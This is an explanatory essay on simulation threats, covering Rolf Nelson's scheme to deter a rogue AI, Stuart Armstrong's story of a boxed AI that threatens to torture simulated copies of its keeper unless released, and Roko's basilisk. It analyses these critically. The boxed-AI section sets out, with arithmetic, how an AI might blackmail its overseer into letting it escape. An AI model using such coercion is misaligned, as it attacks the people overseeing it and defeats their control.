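# Simulation threats after Rolf Nelson: Armstrong's boxed AI, Roko's basilisk and Turchin's message to future AI

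## Rolf Nelson's 2007 proposal and the ideas it needs

A simulation threat works by making its target unsure whether it is in the real world or a simulation. Someone announces that simulated copies of the target exist or will exist, that each copy has the same experiences as the original, and that any copy that misbehaves will be punished. Because the target cannot tell whether it is the original or a copy, it has a reason to behave well even if nobody has any power over the original.

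Rolf Nelson, a contributor to the futurist mailing list SL4, proposed in 2007 to use such a threat against a rogue AI, one whose goals conflict with human survival. A benevolent AI, one that protects human lives and interests, would run the simulations. The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar argument about human beings in 2004, as Nelson noted in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007), a post on the blog where he developed his idea. Three later proposals use the same ideas. In 2010 Stuart Armstrong described an AI, locked in a box, that threatens to simulate its human keeper. Roko's basilisk, also from 2010, is an argument about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Alexey Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* (2021), which first appeared in 2017, is an open text for machines to read that names Nelson's proposal and revises it.

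### The promise and its arithmetic

Nelson's message to SL4 was titled "How to Deter a Rogue AI by Using Your First-mover Advantage". He assumes only two possible futures. In 2040 people either build a benevolent AI, and all is well, or accidentally release a rogue AI whose only goal is to work out some number to 400 decimal places, by a calculation called C. The rogue AI has read everything online, has designed tiny robots that copy themselves, and is about to turn the whole planet into computing hardware, which will kill everyone as a side effect. Nelson stipulated that nothing anyone does before 2040 can make the good scenario more likely. He then asked what a person in 2007 could still do, and answered as follows.

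1. In 2007 the person makes a loud, public and credible promise about what will happen if the benevolent AI arrives.
2. If it does arrive, then in about 2050 the person asks it to create a copy of the rogue AI that people might have built instead. The copy gets the beliefs, goals and observations that the original would have had, and runs until it believes it is about to decide the fate of mankind.
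3. If the copy tries to destroy mankind, the person pulls the plug and the copy never finishes C. If it relents, rewrites its code to become benevolent and finds a harmless way to do the calculation, it may finish.
4. Now suppose that the rogue AI arrives in 2040 after all. It has read the promise. Whatever it observes, the copy in 2050 would observe too, so it cannot be sure which of the two it is.
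5. Destroying mankind would gain it a little if it is real and cost it everything if it is the copy. It may therefore hold back.

The people who keep the promise are already safe, so it does them no good. It might do good in a world where people are not safe, but there may be nobody left there to keep it. The proposal therefore works only if the rogue AI cannot tell which of these worlds it is in.

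In a draft of October 2007, Nelson quantified how unsure the AI has to be. The draft concerns a version of AIXI, a mathematical idealisation of an AI that maximises a reward signal. He set the AI's payoff at 1 if it seizes the world without regard for people, at 0.999 if it seizes the world but leaves people reasonable autonomy, and at 0 if the benevolent AI shuts it off. Let *p* be the probability the AI assigns to being the simulated copy. Ruthlessness then has an expected payoff of (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0, or 1 − *p*. Restraint has a payoff of 0.999 in either case, so it has the higher expected payoff whenever *p* is greater than 0.001. The threshold is this low because restraint gives up only a thousandth of the payoff the AI could have had.

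The draft also tries to explain where *p* would come from. Two programmers, Alice and Bob, toss a coin for the right to build an AI. Bob would build AIXI by mistake. Alice would succeed in building a benevolent AI, which would then simulate the AIXI that Bob would have built. AIXI receives the same inputs whoever wins. It weighs each hypothesis by the length of the shortest program that would produce those inputs, and each extra bit halves the hypothesis's probability. The programs for "Alice won" and "Bob won" share the whole history of the world up to the toss. After that, they differ mainly in how they identify the AI, for example as the second powerful AI ever to exist if Alice won, or the first if Bob won. The threat still works if the "Alice won" program is up to about ten bits longer than the "Bob won" program, since 2 to the power of 10 is roughly 1,000.

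That generous margin depends on postulates that Nelson himself called unrealistic. One is that AIXI can predict what the benevolent AI will do. The AIXI in the draft treats any future it cannot compute as having no reward, so if the benevolent AI were too complex for it to predict, AIXI would disregard the simulated world and behave as if its world were real.

### The reward, and the second promise

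Turchin reproduces Nelson's second promise almost word for word but paraphrases the first and leaves out the reward. In Nelson's wording, the copy that relents gets to finish C. Nelson did not offer to release the copy into the real world or to do anything there on its behalf.

For an AI that wants a calculation done, this hardly matters, because the computer running the simulation is real and digits worked out inside the simulation are as good as any others. A paperclip maximizer, the standard imaginary rogue AI, wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. If it does not count simulated paperclips, it gets nothing in the simulated case whatever it does. With Nelson's figures, ruthlessness is worth (1 − *p*) × 1 and restraint (1 − *p*) × 0.999, so ruthlessness is the better choice at every value of *p* below 1. In *Things that could go wrong* (2007), a list of ways the scheme might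 fail, Nelson included an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. A promise of real paperclips for the well-behaved copy would restore the incentive, but the first promise does not offer them.

Nelson reasoned that both AIs would be much cleverer than he was and might as well do the hard thinking, so he made a second promise. In 2050 he would ask the benevolent AI to consider every concrete promise he could have made in 2007 and name the one that would have worked best on a rogue AI. He would then act as though he had made that promise. Nobody in 2007 needs to know its content, because the rogue AI can try to work it out for itself and would have to reckon with the answer. Nelson saw a danger that the benevolent AI might quietly refuse to cooperate, and he pledged to do what he could to reduce that risk.

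In November Nelson turned this into an "Open Promise" that a whole group could make. Keeping the promise may take no more than about 0.00001 of the group's resources after advanced AI arrives. The promise must improve humanity's prospects by at least the same factor, for instance by lowering the chance of destruction from 50% to below 49.9995%. It may not require anything that the society of the time, or the individual concerned, considers blatantly unethical. Nelson gave inflicting pain on simulated beings as an example of what might be prohibited. If no promise meets these conditions, nobody has to do anything.

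### Which one am I?

Self-locating uncertainty is not knowing which of several indistinguishable observers one is. Elga's example is Dr. Evil, who sits in an impregnable base on the moon and is about to destroy the Earth. People on Earth tell him that they have made a duplicate of him, in a replica of the base, with experiences identical to his, and that they will torture the duplicate unless it surrenders. Dr. Evil may know every fact about both bases and still not know which of the two men he is. Elga concluded that a rational Dr. Evil should surrender, though Elga was "not entirely comfortable" with this.

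Nelson guessed that Elga would not really give in if he were in that position. He had already conceded, in a non-technical introduction to his own idea, that "neither you nor I would ever accept this line of reasoning". He hoped that a machine might accept it. The concession does little to weaken his proposal, which targets a machine, but it counts against any version of the threat with a human target. Nelson wrote his post on Elga's paper months after his message to SL4, having just noticed the paper through a link in somebody's comment. By that account, he had reached a very similar scheme without Elga's help, so resemblance alone is poor evidence of borrowing among these ideas.

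A second source of doubt is the simulation argument, from Nick Bostrom's *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (2003). Bostrom argues that at least one of three things is true: almost no civilisation survives long enough to run detailed simulations of its ancestors, almost none that survives cares to run them, or we are almost certainly living in one. If the future holds a thousand simulated copies of the year 2007, for example, someone who seems to be living in 2007 should bet on being simulated. The promise in Nelson's scheme is itself supposed to supply the simulations, so the scheme does not depend on Bostrom being right about the world at large.

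The plan does depend on the simulations being convincing. Bostrom thinks that a simulator could fill in microscopic detail only when somebody looks, but might have to represent computers continuously, down to their individual logic elements. A rogue AI would have many computers. One of Nelson's correspondents suggested that it might deliberately use more computation to see whether its world could keep up, and Nelson accepted this as a way for the plan to fail. Michael Vassar, commenting on the same post, objected that the AI might conclude that it is probably in some other type of simulation, where sparing humans is not the best policy. So a good share of the AI's doubt about whether its world is real has to come from the possibility that it is in a testing simulation, one that someone runs to see how the AI treats humans, with consequences that depend on the result.

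### Keeping a promise that no longer pays

Precommitment means binding oneself to an action that one might not want to carry out when the time comes. A government that outlaws ransom payments does this. Once kidnappers hold a hostage, paying may be the better course, but kidnappers who know the law forbids it have less reason to take hostages. Nelson's promise must be just as binding, because by 2050 the danger will be over, and running the simulations will use resources without protecting anyone in that world. Vassar doubted that people could bind themselves to do it.

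The target can also try to commit itself in advance. Before it looks at the outside world, a rogue AI might alter its own mind so that simulation threats no longer influence it. A benevolent AI that simulated it would then see that threats couldn't deter it, and would have no reason to make them. The obvious answer is for the benevolent AI to switch off every copy that destroys humanity, whether or not that copy has made itself immune to threats. The rogue AI then gains nothing by altering itself, and is back to comparing 1 − *p* with 0.999. Neither side really moves first, since each is reacting to a forecast of the other.

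Newcomb's problem is the standard puzzle about decisions that somebody else has predicted. A very reliable predictor puts two boxes in front of you, and you can take either the closed box alone or both. One box is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is closed, and holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. Causal decision theory is the view that you should choose the act with the best effects. On this view you should take both boxes, because your choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the closed one. People who take both usually leave with $1,000, while those who take only the closed box usually leave with $1,000,000.

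Timeless and updateless decision theory recommend taking only the closed box. On these theories, an agent chooses the policy that does best given that others can predict it. In the timeless version, the agent reasons as if it were settling the result of a calculation that the predictor has also performed. In the updateless version, the agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Parfit's hitchhiker shows how these theories differ in practice from causal decision theory. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. In town, paying has no further benefit for him, so a man who follows causal decision theory would not pay. The driver foresees this and leaves him behind, but she would give the ride to a man whose policy is to pay.

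The rogue AI in Nelson's proposal does not need either of these newer theories to take the threat into account. If it is the simulated copy, attacking humanity will cause someone to shut it down, and a causal reasoner can weigh that risk like any other. The theories matter more for whether the simulations are run in 2050. By then, a purely causal reasoner has no reason to run them unless something else binds it to the promise, but an updateless reasoner may keep the promise because doing so is part of the policy that gave humanity its best chance.

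Two parties who cannot communicate can still strike a bargain, called an acausal deal, if each acts on its prediction of the other. Suppose that a benevolent AI and a rogue AI would arise in different possible futures. The benevolent AI uses a little of its computing power to run the calculation the rogue AI values most, because it predicts that the rogue AI, in its own future, would leave humanity alone in return. The rogue AI reasons the same way. Each must predict the other well and make doing its own part depend on that prediction. If one party would do its part regardless, or would never do it, the other has no reason to bargain.

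An acausal threat uses a punishment where a deal uses a benefit, and this gives the target an option that it lacks in a deal. If the target predictably never yields, making the threat achieves nothing, and carrying it out only uses up the threatener's resources. Nelson's proposal combines a threat with a deal, since the copy can lose its calculation or be allowed to complete it.

### The four parts of a simulation threat

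Any simulation threat has to fill in four blanks, and Nelson's does so as follows.

1. Who makes the threat? People alive in 2007 make it, and they rely on a benevolent AI that does not yet exist to carry it out.
2. Who may be simulated? The rogue AI may be. The people who make the threat are never in doubt about their own position.
3. What happens to the simulated party? It loses its calculation if it destroys humanity and completes it if it relents. Nelson's first promise involves no torture.
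4. Why should the target believe the threat? It has a public promise, plus whatever grounds it can find for thinking that someone will be able and willing to keep it. Turchin considers this the weak point: a rogue AI may doubt that Nelson will have access to a benevolent AI in 2050, that such an AI could model it accurately, or that anyone will ever build one. Nelson himself thought the chance of success small but not negligible, and offered the scheme only as a possible last line of defence.

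## Stuart Armstrong's boxed AI that threatens to simulate its keeper

In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, published a short story called "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality and AI. It was part of a debate about whether people could make a dangerous AI safe by confining it to a machine that can only exchange text with a human keeper. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, thought they could not, because a clever enough AI would persuade its keeper to release it. To demonstrate this, he had played the AI in two-hour text conversations and persuaded at least two sceptics to let him out. Armstrong's story gives one argument that a real AI might try.

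### From threatening the copies to threatening Dave

Dave, the keeper, has just refused the AI's latest plea. The AI says that if he doesn't let it out, it will create several million perfect, conscious copies of him and torture each for a thousand subjective years. At this point Dave himself is in no danger, so the threat works only if he cares about the copies.

The AI adds that every copy will start in exactly the situation Dave was in five minutes ago and will relive everything since. The torture will begin only if the copy decides not to let the AI out. Finally, the AI asks how certain Dave is that he is really outside the box. One reader answered "Don't care" to each of the first two statements and gave a longer answer involving thermite to the question.

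This reverses Nelson's proposal, because the AI makes the threat and the human has to wonder whether his world is real. The AI also offers no reward beyond escape from torture for a copy that agrees. A small doubt was enough to sway Nelson's rogue AI, which lost little by holding back. But Dave might lose everything he values outside the box, so the AI needs him to be nearly sure that he is a copy, and it relies on the large number of copies to convince him.

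### The calculation with a million copies

The arithmetic is easiest in the version from Scott Alexander's *The Hour I First Believed* (Slate Star Codex, 2018), which named the idea "simulation capture". The AI claims to have made a million copies of Dave five minutes ago, so they would already exist when he hears about them. Suppose there are N copies and Dave thinks he is equally likely to be any of the N + 1 people having this experience. He then assigns a probability of 1/(N + 1) to being outside the simulation. Let T be how bad torture would be for him and R how bad releasing the AI would be.

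- If he refuses, he suffers T if he is a copy, so the expected cost is N × T/(N + 1).
- If he agrees, he does damage R only if he is the original, since a copy has no real box to open. The expected cost is R/(N + 1).

Agreeing is therefore better whenever N × T is greater than R. With N = 1,000,000, Dave thinks he has about a one-in-a-million chance of being outside, and he refuses only if releasing the AI would be more than a million times as bad as his own thousand years of torture. If he expects release to kill eight billion people and counts his torture as equal to a thousand deaths, R is eight million times T, and he refuses. But the AI chooses N, and if it had claimed ten million copies, Dave would have let it out.

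All this assumes that the AI is telling the truth and will spare the copies that agree. It also treats Dave's choice as his alone, but if the copies are perfect, whatever reasoning persuades one of them persuades them all, including the real Dave. If Dave cares about the real world even when he is a copy, agreeing costs R for certain, and he should agree only if T × N/(N + 1) is greater than R. With a million copies, that is practically the same as asking whether T is greater than R, and adding more copies hardly changes it. One commenter made the same point without algebra by asking whether you are willing to be tortured to save the world. If Dave adds up the suffering of all the copies, the comparison again includes N × T. The commenter replied that copies who count morally "also get a vote", and that they would vote to refuse.

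Armstrong uses the future tense, saying the AI *will* create the copies if Dave refuses. Another commenter concluded from this that no copies existed yet, so he could not be one. But a copy made later would relive the conversation and hear the same future tense. The wording does make the argument unstable, though. If the AI creates copies only after the original refuses, a Dave who is sure he will agree can also be sure he is the original, whose agreement does the most harm. Once he resolves to refuse, he must again think he is probably a copy. Alexander's change of tense avoids this because the copies in his version exist whatever Dave decides.

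### The reset button

Yudkowsky replied that he always presses "Reset" in situations like this, and so will never find himself in one. He meant that an AI able to simulate him would discover that he always resets it and would have no reason to make the threat, not that he would cut the power before the torture began. An AI that can't predict that he will reset it can hardly make perfect copies of him.

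This protects only people who really have the disposition. One commenter imagined the AI apologising for mistaking him for Dave and asking him to send Dave back. Another worried that the AI might simulate people very like Yudkowsky who do not press the button. Those copies would give the real Yudkowsky little reason to doubt where he is, but they could still suffer. In practice, much depends on who sits at the terminal, and another comment recommends a Dave who follows moral rules rather than weighing consequences case by case.

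Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, noted that the AI could instead say it has already simulated Dave, seen what he decides, and tortured or spared the copies accordingly. If Dave is the original, pressing reset can't prevent torture that has already happened. The scenario becomes a version of Newcomb's problem, with past torture in place of the money in the closed box. A causal reasoner who knows he is the original can ignore the threat, since releasing the AI won't undo anything, but an updateless reasoner can't, because his policy determined what the AI found when it simulated him. His policy also affected whether the AI had any reason to threaten him, however, so he still favors refusing as long as AIs tend not to threaten people who refuse.

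### Refusing blackmail without a proof

Wei Dai also raised a more general worry, that a rogue AI could extort concessions from a benevolent AI, which cares about people, by threatening to torture simulated ones. He did not think that anyone could extort a paperclip maximizer this way. Yudkowsky thought the right policy was obviously to ignore blackmail but accept trades that benefit both sides. He admitted that he was not sure how to derive this policy, because it relied on parts of timeless and updateless decision theory that nobody had worked out. Somebody at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation he co-founded, had nevertheless written on a whiteboard that the institute "does NOT negotiate with counterfactual terrorists".

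A derivation would need to distinguish a threat from an offer. Someone who offers a paperclip maximizer 100 paperclips could also be described as threatening to make 900 fewer than they might have. Wei Dai suggested using as a baseline what would happen if each party went about its own business without trying to influence the other. He conceded that he had no rigorous definition of this, and his opponent saw nothing in decision theory that makes inaction the natural baseline.

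The AI's motives may also matter. Suppose it is already torturing a billion beings and offers to stop in exchange for something. One commenter would agree if the AI tortures for enjoyment, but not if it started in order to get something in exchange for stopping. Someone else accepted the distinction but pointed out that the AI might have decided long ago to enjoy torture, to have better material for blackmail.

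Dave's case is easier to classify. The AI has no use for the copies except to frighten him, so its threat is blackmail by any of these tests. Showing that refusal is always the best policy is harder. Yudkowsky later sounded more confident. A wiki article, *Roko's basilisk*, quotes him as saying that rational agents should ignore blackmail under "Newcomblike" decision theories, but the quoted passage does not derive this from the theories.

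### Who commits first?

The missing derivation matters most if the blackmailer can make commitments too. Dave's habit of pressing reset won't deter an AI that has committed itself to threatening everyone, whatever they have resolved to do. It threatens Dave, Dave resets it, and both are worse off. The commenter who described this case concluded that the advantage goes to whoever makes a commitment known first. By that reasoning, anyone who expects to blackmail somebody should announce now that they will ignore other people's resolutions to refuse, but people who expect to be blackmailed can announce just as early that they will refuse regardless.

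A commitment deters only people who know about it. Dave would be better off if the AI could not make one, so it is unclear why he would check whether it has. One answer in the thread was that the AI may have committed itself to punishing people who refuse to check. The reply was that Dave would need a reason to believe that too. He can decline to read any proof the AI shows him, and if he did read it, he might well miss a deliberate flaw.

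If the AI's story is true, Dave has the advantage, because the AI has simulated him and knows what he has resolved to do, while he knows only what it has typed on his screen. The AI might still have committed to its threat before it simulated anyone, but that gamble is worthwhile only if enough keepers give in.

### Could a boxed AI simulate anyone?

Many readers didn't believe the AI, which knows Dave through a text terminal. One compared reconstructing a person from small talk to compressing a film into a few hundred bytes. That is a good objection to perfect copies, but it does less to remove Dave's doubt about whether he is a copy, because a copy with invented memories has no way to compare them with the real Dave's.

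One long comment describes a version of the threat in which the simulated beings need not resemble the keeper. If the keeper refuses, the AI simulates several million thinking beings in conversations like this one and tortures them whatever they answer. Anyone who says no can infer that the keeper outside said no too, so the simulations exist and they are almost certainly in one. Saying yes leaves open the better possibility that they are outside and that no simulations will ever exist. This argument should persuade someone who follows evidential decision theory, which recommends the act that would be the best news about one's situation. It should not persuade a causal reasoner, because saying yes rescues no simulated being and may release a dangerous AI.

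Computing power is a harder limit. Having a million copies relive five minutes each takes about nine and a half years of simulated experience, but torturing them all for a thousand years takes a billion years, and the AI would have to simulate all of this before Dave reached the switch. It would do better to bluff, since Dave can't see inside the box and the AI gains nothing by torturing copies after he has refused. Every copy also meets an AI that claims to be running millions of copies, and if all those claims were true, the simulations would nest forever. Most AIs that make this threat must therefore be lying. This should not reassure Dave much, because the people who hear the false threat are mostly copies.

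Armstrong added a note asking readers to suppose they know from the AI's design that it is trustworthy. This rules out a bluff, but it makes the threat harder to explain. One reader observed that a perfectly honest AI with good intentions could get out more easily by promising to be benevolent. If it threatens its keeper instead, it probably cannot make that promise truthfully.

### Outbidding the AI

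Another proposal in the thread exploits the AI's limited hardware. It assumes that the box is about a metre across and contains present-day computers. Dave commits that once he has created a superintelligent AI, he will have it spend a significant fraction of a galaxy's resources on simulating him in this conversation. Copies that refuse to open the box will get a surprise party, followed by a blissful posthuman existence.

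The comment calls these "defensive simulations". Suppose there are M of them and the reward is worth B to each. Dave might now be any of N + M + 1 people. Refusing has an expected value of (M × B − N × T)/(N + M + 1), and agreeing has an expected value of −R/(N + M + 1), so he should refuse when M × B + R is greater than N × T. If the AI has a million copies and the torture is a thousand times as bad as the reward is good, slightly more than a billion defensive simulations are enough even if R is zero. They won't help a negative utilitarian, who gives suffering far more weight than happiness and so sets B close to zero. The comment advises people to abandon that view, partly by having more pleasant experiences.

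A commenter cited Adam Elga's paper "Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief", which defends the principle behind Dave's 1/(N + 1): someone who learns that he has an exact duplicate should think it equally likely that he is the original or the duplicate. Dr. Evil has one duplicate, so N is 1 and he should surrender if T is greater than R. For him R is only the loss of a wicked plan, and his surrender saves the Earth, whereas Dave's might doom it. Elga was already uncomfortable with the thought that the Earth's fate could depend on a "brain race", in which each side tries to produce more duplicates than the other.

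One critic in the thread said Elga's error was responding to threats at all, and called the confusion about who one is "merely an icing". Dave can accept Elga's probabilities and still refuse, if he has good reason to follow a policy of never yielding.

Alexander's retelling adds the more speculative idea that two exact copies may share a single stream of consciousness. If so, when the AI makes its million copies slightly different from Dave, 99.9999% of his consciousness goes with them. A Slate Star Codex reader objected that, on this view, a man on Earth would become half as conscious when somebody built his replica on the Moon. The threat to Dave doesn't depend on this idea, since it's enough that he is unsure whether he is the original or a copy.

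### Nelson in the post and the thread

Defensive simulations easily outnumber the hostile ones only if the AI has to work inside its box. One commenter pointed out that the AI could instead commit to torturing Dave later, with far more computing power, if it ever escaped by some other route, "like in Rolf Nelson's original suggestion" for deterring rogue AIs. Other AIs with the same goals might do it on its behalf, so resetting this one would not remove the danger. Dave would then have to weight the copies that a hostile AI might run after an escape by the chance that it ever gets out, and discount his own promised copies in the same way.

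Another commenter calls the story "a fun twist on Rolf Nelson's AI deterrence idea" but doubts that the two cases are symmetrical. Nelson's benevolent AI would run its simulations in a future where people were already safe. The boxed AI can't carry out a threat of later punishment unless it gets out, and if Dave lets it out, it has no need to punish him. Someone replied that the threat is therefore only as credible as the AI's chance of escaping and taking over the world without Dave's help. If that chance is high, negotiating might make sense.

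Armstrong's post does not mention Nelson, and neither does Alexander, who credits the idea to Armstrong. The explicit link to Nelson comes from the commenters. Armstrong could easily have come across Nelson's idea, since a user called rolf_nelson had posted an article about the Amanda Knox murder case on the same site a few hours earlier, but that shows only that both men wrote there.

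## Roko's basilisk and the threat from a future AI to people alive now

On 23 July 2010, five months after Armstrong's story, a LessWrong user called Roko described a threat from an AI that did not exist yet. Yudkowsky soon deleted Roko's post, "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", and banned the topic, so most people know the argument only from retellings. RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, reproduces the central passage in its article *Roko's basilisk*.

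A basilisk is a legendary reptile that can kill with a glance. One commenter compared the post to the "basilisk" in a 1988 story by David Langford, an image that destroys the mind of anyone who sees it. In early 2011, another user coined the name "Roko's basilisk".

### What Roko argued

The day before, Roko had written about people who think that preventing human extinction matters most and that the Singularity Institute is the best place to donate. They find it hard to keep anything for themselves or their families without guilt, and some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the donations. His second post gave these people a reason to feel afraid as well as guilty.

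The AI in Roko's argument is benevolent. It acts on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition" (CEV), Yudkowsky's term for what people would want if they knew more and had thought it through.

1. More than 150,000 people die every day, and a benevolent AI could save them. It would therefore prefer that people had built it sooner, and that they had spent more on reducing existential risks, such as the risk of human extinction.
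2. It cannot change the past. But some people who live before it can think about what it will do, and may act on their prediction.
3. If they predict that it will punish anyone who knew about existential risks but did not give all their disposable income to reducing them, they have a reason to give more.
4. The AI may therefore have precommitted to punishing such people.

People who have never taken an interest in existential risk can't respond to the threat, so the AI has no reason to punish them. Roko imagined a future of "fun and plenty" for them and a "living hell" for perhaps the less generous half of those who had tried to help. He added that anyone who gives more out of fear becomes an even better target. He thought this was unjust, but that a utilitarian would commit this kind of injustice.

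Roko's way out relied on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Someone who buys a lottery ticket will win in some branch. If they commit beforehand to giving all the winnings to AI research, they have kept their side of the bargain, and the versions of them who lose can keep their income. When someone asked whether he was doing this, he answered "sure".

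The AI would have little apparent reason to accept a lottery ticket in place of a donation. A $2 ticket with a one-in-300-million chance of winning $300 million yields $1 on average, which is less than the $2 the buyer could have donated. One enormous donation might achieve something that many small ones can't, but an AI that wanted this could demand both the ticket and the buyer's income.

### What the retellings change

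Rob Bensinger's *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko's basilisk* (2015) corrects the popular story that Roko urged everyone to help build the AI before it punished them. Roko wanted the Singularity Institute to replace CEV with a goal that could not lead an AI to punish people who were trying to reduce existential risk. When a commenter under the original post objected that threats of torture would produce a mob storming the institute, not more donations, Roko replied, "Right, and I am on the side of the mob with pitchforks." As Bensinger points out, "if we build this AI, it will punish us" can be a reason not to build it.

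Retellings have changed other details too. James Felton's 2025 IFLScience article attributes to Yudkowsky a statement that somebody at the Singularity Institute had terrible nightmares about the idea, but Roko wrote it, and Yudkowsky quoted it to rebuke him. The nightmares suggest that the idea was circulating at the institute before Roko posted it.

Roko's AI might simulate people to predict what they would do, and then punish the simulations. Roko did not use Armstrong's argument that you may already be one of the simulations, so his threat could frighten a person in 2010 only if they expected to live until the AI arrived or cared about a copy it would make later. RationalWiki's editors note that the threat has no force for anyone who does not regard the copy's suffering as their own. West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026) makes the same objection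 more bluntly, saying it shouldn't matter much that a tortured character in a simulation has your name.

Self-locating uncertainty would answer that objection, because someone who might be the copy has a selfish reason to worry. Later readers often add this uncertainty to Roko's argument. One commenter on Bensinger's post presents the boxed AI's threat as an application of Roko's argument, although Armstrong published the threat five months before Roko published his argument.

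### Can anyone predict the AI's policy?

The threat is easiest to understand with two computer programs, one of which runs years before the other. The later program is written to bring about outcomes the earlier one ranks high if the earlier one has sent it a large sum of money, and outcomes it ranks low otherwise. If the earlier program has a copy of the later one's source code, it can read the threat and pay. But nobody has the source code of a future superintelligence. Yudkowsky wrote in 2014 that nobody on Earth, himself included, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed this way even if they tried.

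The AI gains from a policy of punishment only if people's expectations depend on what it will really do, so they need more than a vague idea of the AI. Suppose that a person who expects punishment makes extra donations worth V to the AI. Let *a* be the probability that they expect punishment if the AI's policy is to punish, and *b* the probability if its policy is to leave people alone. Punishment then gains the AI (*a* − *b*) × V on average, and the policy is worth adopting only if this is greater than its expected cost, C.

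For a program that can read the source code, *a* may be close to 1 and *b* close to 0. But someone who fears punishment because of a blog post would be just as afraid if the AI were going to be harmless, so *a* equals *b* and the AI gains nothing, however large V is. A defender of the argument could reply that people's guesses must be slightly more accurate than chance, and that V is vast. If V is a billion times C, a difference between *a* and *b* of slightly more than one in a billion is enough. But the difference could just as easily be negative, if the people most worried about punishment also take the most care to build an AI that will not punish anyone.

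In Armstrong's scenario, an AI that already exists types the threat on Dave's screen. The AI does the difficult modelling, and Dave only has to judge whether the threat might be true. In Roko's scenario, nobody delivers the threat, so the human has to predict it.

### Would the threat change what people do?

The threat backfires if people respond like the mob with pitchforks and oppose AI research. V is then negative, and the AI would do better to be known for its mercy. Roko's version also spares people who know nothing about existential risk, so anyone who believed it would have a reason to keep their friends from learning about that risk. People who predictably ignore blackmail, as Yudkowsky advised, give the AI no reason to threaten them.

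Even willing helpers may have little influence. The novelist Charles Stross pointed out that if the AI emerges from a simpler program that repeatedly improves itself, people alive now are only very indirectly responsible for it. He compared punishing them to punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother for having children.

A forum post called *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* argues that the threat could work because many people find it deeply disturbing. Their distress shows that *a* is above zero, but *b* may be just as high, and the distress doesn't show that frightened people give more money. Bensinger observed that writers who describe the basilisk as a fundraising argument never cite anyone who used it that way.

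### Why punish anyone afterwards?

Once the AI exists, punishing people for what they did in 2010 uses up resources and can't make it exist any sooner, so an AI that reasons causally would not do it. Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the threat, but he did not think it was decisive, because of the prisoner's dilemma.

In one version of that puzzle, two players each get $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $15 and the other gets nothing. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so two causal reasoners end up with $1 each. But two copies of the same program know that they will make the same choice, so under timeless decision theory they should both cooperate and get $10 each. Roko's argument assumes a similar link between the AI's decision to punish and a person's prediction of it. If such a link can make cooperation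 rational, it may also make carrying out a threat rational.

Yudkowsky replied that the AI would do better to let people believe in the punishment and then torture nobody. This is like defecting while the other player cooperates, the outcome each player in a prisoner's dilemma most prefers. People can rule this out only if they know the AI extremely well, so the argument again depends on how far *a* exceeds *b*. No one has shown, either, that an agent following timeless or updateless decision theory would make such threats or give in to them.

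A commenter on *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a forum post that defends the threat, asked whether it could ever be rational to punish a copy because the original had imagined being copied. The question doesn't arise if the AI's builders program it to punish everyone who didn't help them. The AI would then need no decision theory to carry out the threat, but the threat would come from the builders, and the AI would no longer be the benevolent one Roko had in mind.

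### Would a benevolent AI torture people?

The utilitarian case for torture depends on the lives that an earlier arrival would save. If punishing 10,000 lukewarm donors made the AI arrive a day earlier, it would save 150,000 people, and someone who added up the harms might approve. RationalWiki's editors object that an AI able to recreate a dead donor accurately enough to punish him could presumably also recreate everyone else who died too soon, so delay would do far less harm than Roko assumed. The objection doesn't apply to donors who are still alive when the AI arrives, because the AI could punish them without recreating anyone.

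Yudkowsky put the probability that a benevolent AI would torture people for not helping to create it at about zero. He said that if he expected a design to do so, he would build a different one. He and Roko disagreed about whether Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV) was such a design, but neither wanted anyone to build an AI that would carry out the threat. An AI's designers have the best chance of predicting its policy, and they can also change it.

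### The deletion and the ban

Yudkowsky first responded furiously, calling Roko an idiot and telling him, in capital letters, not to think about superintelligent blackmailers in enough detail to give them a motive. He added that he doubted anyone foolish enough to do this knew the necessary detail, and that he was not sure he knew it himself. Within four hours he deleted the post and all the discussion. He wrote in a notice that the post had psychologically harmed some readers and that he hoped its ideas were false.

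One user protested by threatening to slightly increase the risk of a global catastrophe every time he saw that a moderator had censored a post. He would do this by sending emails to right-wing bloggers that might encourage harmful regulation. Yudkowsky did not give in. Roko deleted all his posts and comments and left. He returned briefly a few months later to say that he wished he had never heard of any of these ideas, and put the chance that they would do harm at about one in 500.

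For the next five years moderators removed discussions of the basilisk, including counterarguments. Distressed readers began writing to RationalWiki, one of the few places that would discuss it. In July 2014 *Slate* published David Auerbach's article "The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time", which described LessWrong users as "freaked out". The webcomic *xkcd* mentioned the basilisk the same year.

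In a fuller explanation on Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky said he had never believed that an AI based on CEV would torture people who had heard of Roko's idea. He had worried that some variant of it might be dangerous, and he saw no reason to leave the post up because readers had nothing to gain from any variant. He was shocked that Roko had promptly published an idea that Roko thought would get people tortured. He admitted that yelling at Roko was foolish, and elsewhere called removing the post "a huge mistake". In his original comment, he doubted that anyone knew enough to be in danger, which fits this account fairly well. But he also warned that Roko might have given superintelligences a stronger motive to do evil, and readers could easily take that as agreement.

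LessWrong lifted the ban in October 2015.

### How many people believed it?

RationalWiki's editors maintain that some LessWrong users took the argument seriously. They report that commenters on the original post complained that reading it had put them in danger, and that other users discussed how to erase traces of themselves so that no AI could reconstruct them. In 2013 Michael Anissimov, who had once handled advocacy for the institute, said people were foolish not to take the idea seriously. A 2016 survey of LessWrong's wider community asked whether respondents had ever felt anxious about the basilisk. Of the 1,606 who answered, 142 (8.8%) said yes, 189 (11.8%) said yes but that they worry about everything, and 1,275 (79.4%) said no.

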